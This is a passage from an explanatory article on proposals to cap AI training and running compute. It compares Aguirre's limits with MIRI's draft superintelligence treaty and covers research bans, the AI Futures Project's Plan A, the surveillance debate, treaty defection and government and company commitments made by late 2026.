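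The second limit is meant to keep the most general systems from working too fast for people to supervise. Aguirre used a leaked estimate that GPT-4 needed 560 trillion FLOP to produce one token, and assumed that about seven tokens a second would match human thought, which comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives a much lower figure. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a computer running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could in principle produce some 12,000 tokens a second. Delays in fetching data from memory would reduce this, but probably not to anywhere near human speed. The limit would have to be much lower to do what Aguirre wanted.

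He would introduce the controls in four steps:

1. The US government asks companies to stop training above the limit and encourages other countries to do the same.
2. Within about a year, companies register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any cluster that can reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s needs regular permission to continue from a remote "custodian", which could be the chip's manufacturer. The custodian reports how much computation the chips have done, and the government compares this with the register.
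3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up a United Nations agency, which receives the same reports. They restrict sales of chips to countries that stay out.
4. The agency sets binding limits and can refuse permission for further computation. It lowers the limits if algorithms improve, or raises them if developers can show that larger systems are safe.

Aguirre thought the hardware for a first version already existed. The custodian would see how much a chip had computed but would have no direct access to the model or its data. Research on algorithms and the development of smaller models could continue.

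Aguirre also described how the plan might fail. A developer could connect several networks, each below the limit, into a system with superhuman abilities, although he expected such a system to be easier to inspect than one enormous network. A leading graphics card for home computers ran at 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thirtieth of his limit, and he estimated that chip improvements might bring such a card to the limit in about ten years. Better algorithms could make the training limit useless sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the agency would have to lower the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years to keep preventing equally capable models.

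In 2025 Aguirre expanded the paper into *Keep the Future Human*, which raised the example limits to 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. It also proposed stricter legal liability for developers of systems that were highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have reliable methods for making a superintelligence safe. They think nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they set the limit well below the level at which they expect danger.

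| | Aguirre's 2024 example | MIRI's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training reported in advance or registered | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Counts towards the same limit | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
| Running models | At most 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | No fixed limit, but inspectors monitor the chips |
| Clusters under supervision | From about 10 H100s | Above 16 H100s or the equivalent |
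| Research on algorithms | Unrestricted | Restricted |

Both plans would require supervision of clusters of about the same size, but their training limits differ by a factor of 100. MIRI's limit would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 but allowed training Gopher with approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

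At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilisation costs about $1.4 million, and one of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000. Many university groups could afford the smaller run. Under the draft, they would have to disclose all their code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to visit the site and approve the training in writing.

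Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster above 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and place it in a facility open to inspection. A cluster would also count if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Governments would list the chips by location and serial number, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and production would stop wherever they could not.

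Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a cluster above the limit. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 of them would take this long to perform 10²² FLOP:

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these chips, and 50 percent utilisation. The times for 16 chips are then much shorter:

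| Training compute | 16-bit, 40 percent | 8-bit, 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of existing models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models | 5 years | 2 years |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could hardly train a forbidden model from scratch, but could download an existing model and exceed the limit on further training in ten weeks to six months. This gap may be more serious than the limit for new models suggests, because reinforcement learning has made models considerably more capable.

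Somewhat larger secret clusters would be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 100 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months. Authorities would have to find clusters of this size through sales records, police investigations and informers, much as Hibbard proposed in 2003.

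Inspectors would have little time to react in a large, declared data centre. A cluster of 29,000 H100s that needs 100 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP would perform 10²⁴ in one day. Occasional visits would be useless, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check the owner's description. They could also slow the links between chips to hamper training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

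The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. That body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries would join for access to chips and security guarantees, or under pressure such as sanctions. Scher and colleagues point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

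### Restrictions on research and publishing

The MIRI draft forbids or controls research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A country would have to bar its residents from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

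Scher and colleagues describe research restrictions as "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for making an exception. First, the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, and the treaty would eventually have to cover home computers. Second, some improvements come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an alternative to deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that needs very little compute.

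The early theorists would have recognized all three reasons. If a new idea can replace thousands of chips, the authorities have to regulate ideas, and the objections to Joy's relinquishment apply again, including that it is hard to separate safe work from dangerous work. The draft would have a division of the technical body draw that line and answer researchers' questions about it, but assigning the job would not make the decisions more accurate.

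Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Officials would interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The treaty could also help researchers find other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts, without giving evidence for the figure, that a ban on publishing algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

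Legal precedents exist for restricting technical information, but they do not show that a ban would work. A 1946 US law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even at a private company. The courts never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The United States also restricted encryption methods as weapons until 1996, but could not stop the RSA algorithm from spreading. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay about earlier proposals of this kind, argues that governments can limit hardware without seriously violating individual rights, but would need to watch engineers and researchers closely to enforce limits on software or publishing.

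A research ban could help even if some people broke it, as long as the hardware limits held. If the ban slowed the yearly fall in compute requirements from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, a tenfold fall would take over 12 years instead of about two. Slowing research is a much easier aim than meeting the early theorists' standard, under which a single secret success defeated the whole policy. But a slower average would not protect against one discovery that greatly reduced the compute needed, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not withstand one.

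### Plan A and the argument about surveillance

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a less restrictive plan in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would let AI improve gradually under a shared ceiling on compute instead of halting its development.

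Plan A takes the opposite approach to algorithms from MIRI's draft and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, although after 2030 the two governments would stop them from releasing new open-weight models. Any company with the same compute could use that research to build a comparable system, so no single company or country would gain a decisive lead. Publishing makes sense under Plan A because inspectors would control who has compute, and the plan aims for several countries to have capable AI. MIRI's draft aims to prevent anyone from having more capable AI, so each published improvement would weaken the treaty.

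Critics said Plan A would lead to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander disagreed in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared the plan's rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which cover factories, pharmacies and sales records. Chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies, so they should be easier for governments to supervise. Alexander guessed that the plan would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory burden. He pointed out that the US government had imposed several similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers, with little public protest.

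The comparison works fairly well for registering factories and data centres. But Plan A would eventually let either China or the United States stop the chips in a data centre, and no foreign government has that kind of control over a pharmacy. The MIRI draft is more intrusive still, since it requires inspections of code and data and the tracking of individual researchers.

Many of Alexander's readers were more worried about their own computers. He answered that Plan A covers specialised chips such as the H100, which he priced at $40,000. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, working together. The largest successful training run spread over distant sites had reached only about 0.1 percent of the leading models' scale, and it had used AI chips. That is reassuring for a plan that limits only the largest runs,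 but less so for MIRI's plan, because 0.1 percent of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount that MIRI would forbid.

Plan A allows for controls on consumer hardware if production seems likely to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current rates of growth. Governments might then limit and tax production, or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that people could not train AI on them. Some readers objected that graphics and AI rely on much the same arithmetic, so blocking AI training on a graphics chip might require software that monitors and restricts what its owner does. Others replied that manufacturers could make training inefficient without making it impossible.

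### Defection and concentrated power

A country might sign a treaty and later break it. The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place, so a government that withdrew could seize them and begin a large training run within days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose too much useful AI, and because they judged that close monitoring and the threat of a response would be enough. Countries would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go further to disrupt a project. Scher and colleagues also warned that a government may be tempted to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence itself if it suspects a secret project elsewhere.

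Plan A is meant to make withdrawing from the deal less rewarding. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how each side would hold switches that could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. Each side could also build its data centres in a foreign country, where the other could destroy them without attacking its rival's home territory. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Both governments would have to accept these arrangements before they could address cheating.

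Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would agree to Plan A. It offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms that American leaders are likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Chinese leaders would regard it as containment. Better inspections can make each side more confident that the other is keeping a bargain they have already reached, but they cannot settle how much of its lead the United States should give up.

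Scher and colleagues also expect critics to say that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers and shared control as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Readers who think superintelligence is close will find this persuasive. Those who doubt that it is have to weigh a definite increase in two governments' power against a danger that may never arise.

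The AI Futures Project hopes to spread power more widely, so that by 2035 about ten companies across three to six countries each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander was less confident, warning that a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish algorithms, which spreads it.

### What governments and companies had endorsed by late 2026

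No government had adopted a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and suggested starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, regardless of how much compute it took to build. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so.

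Calls to slow AI development became more common in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed with Amodei's call and also promised to accept outside evaluators. These evaluators could check how much compute a developer had used, but the commitment does not limit the amount.

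Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced regular talks, which it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported on 25 September. Neither limited compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Less than two months after the summit, the US government restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad. MIRI's draft would require the two governments to station inspectors in each other's data centres.
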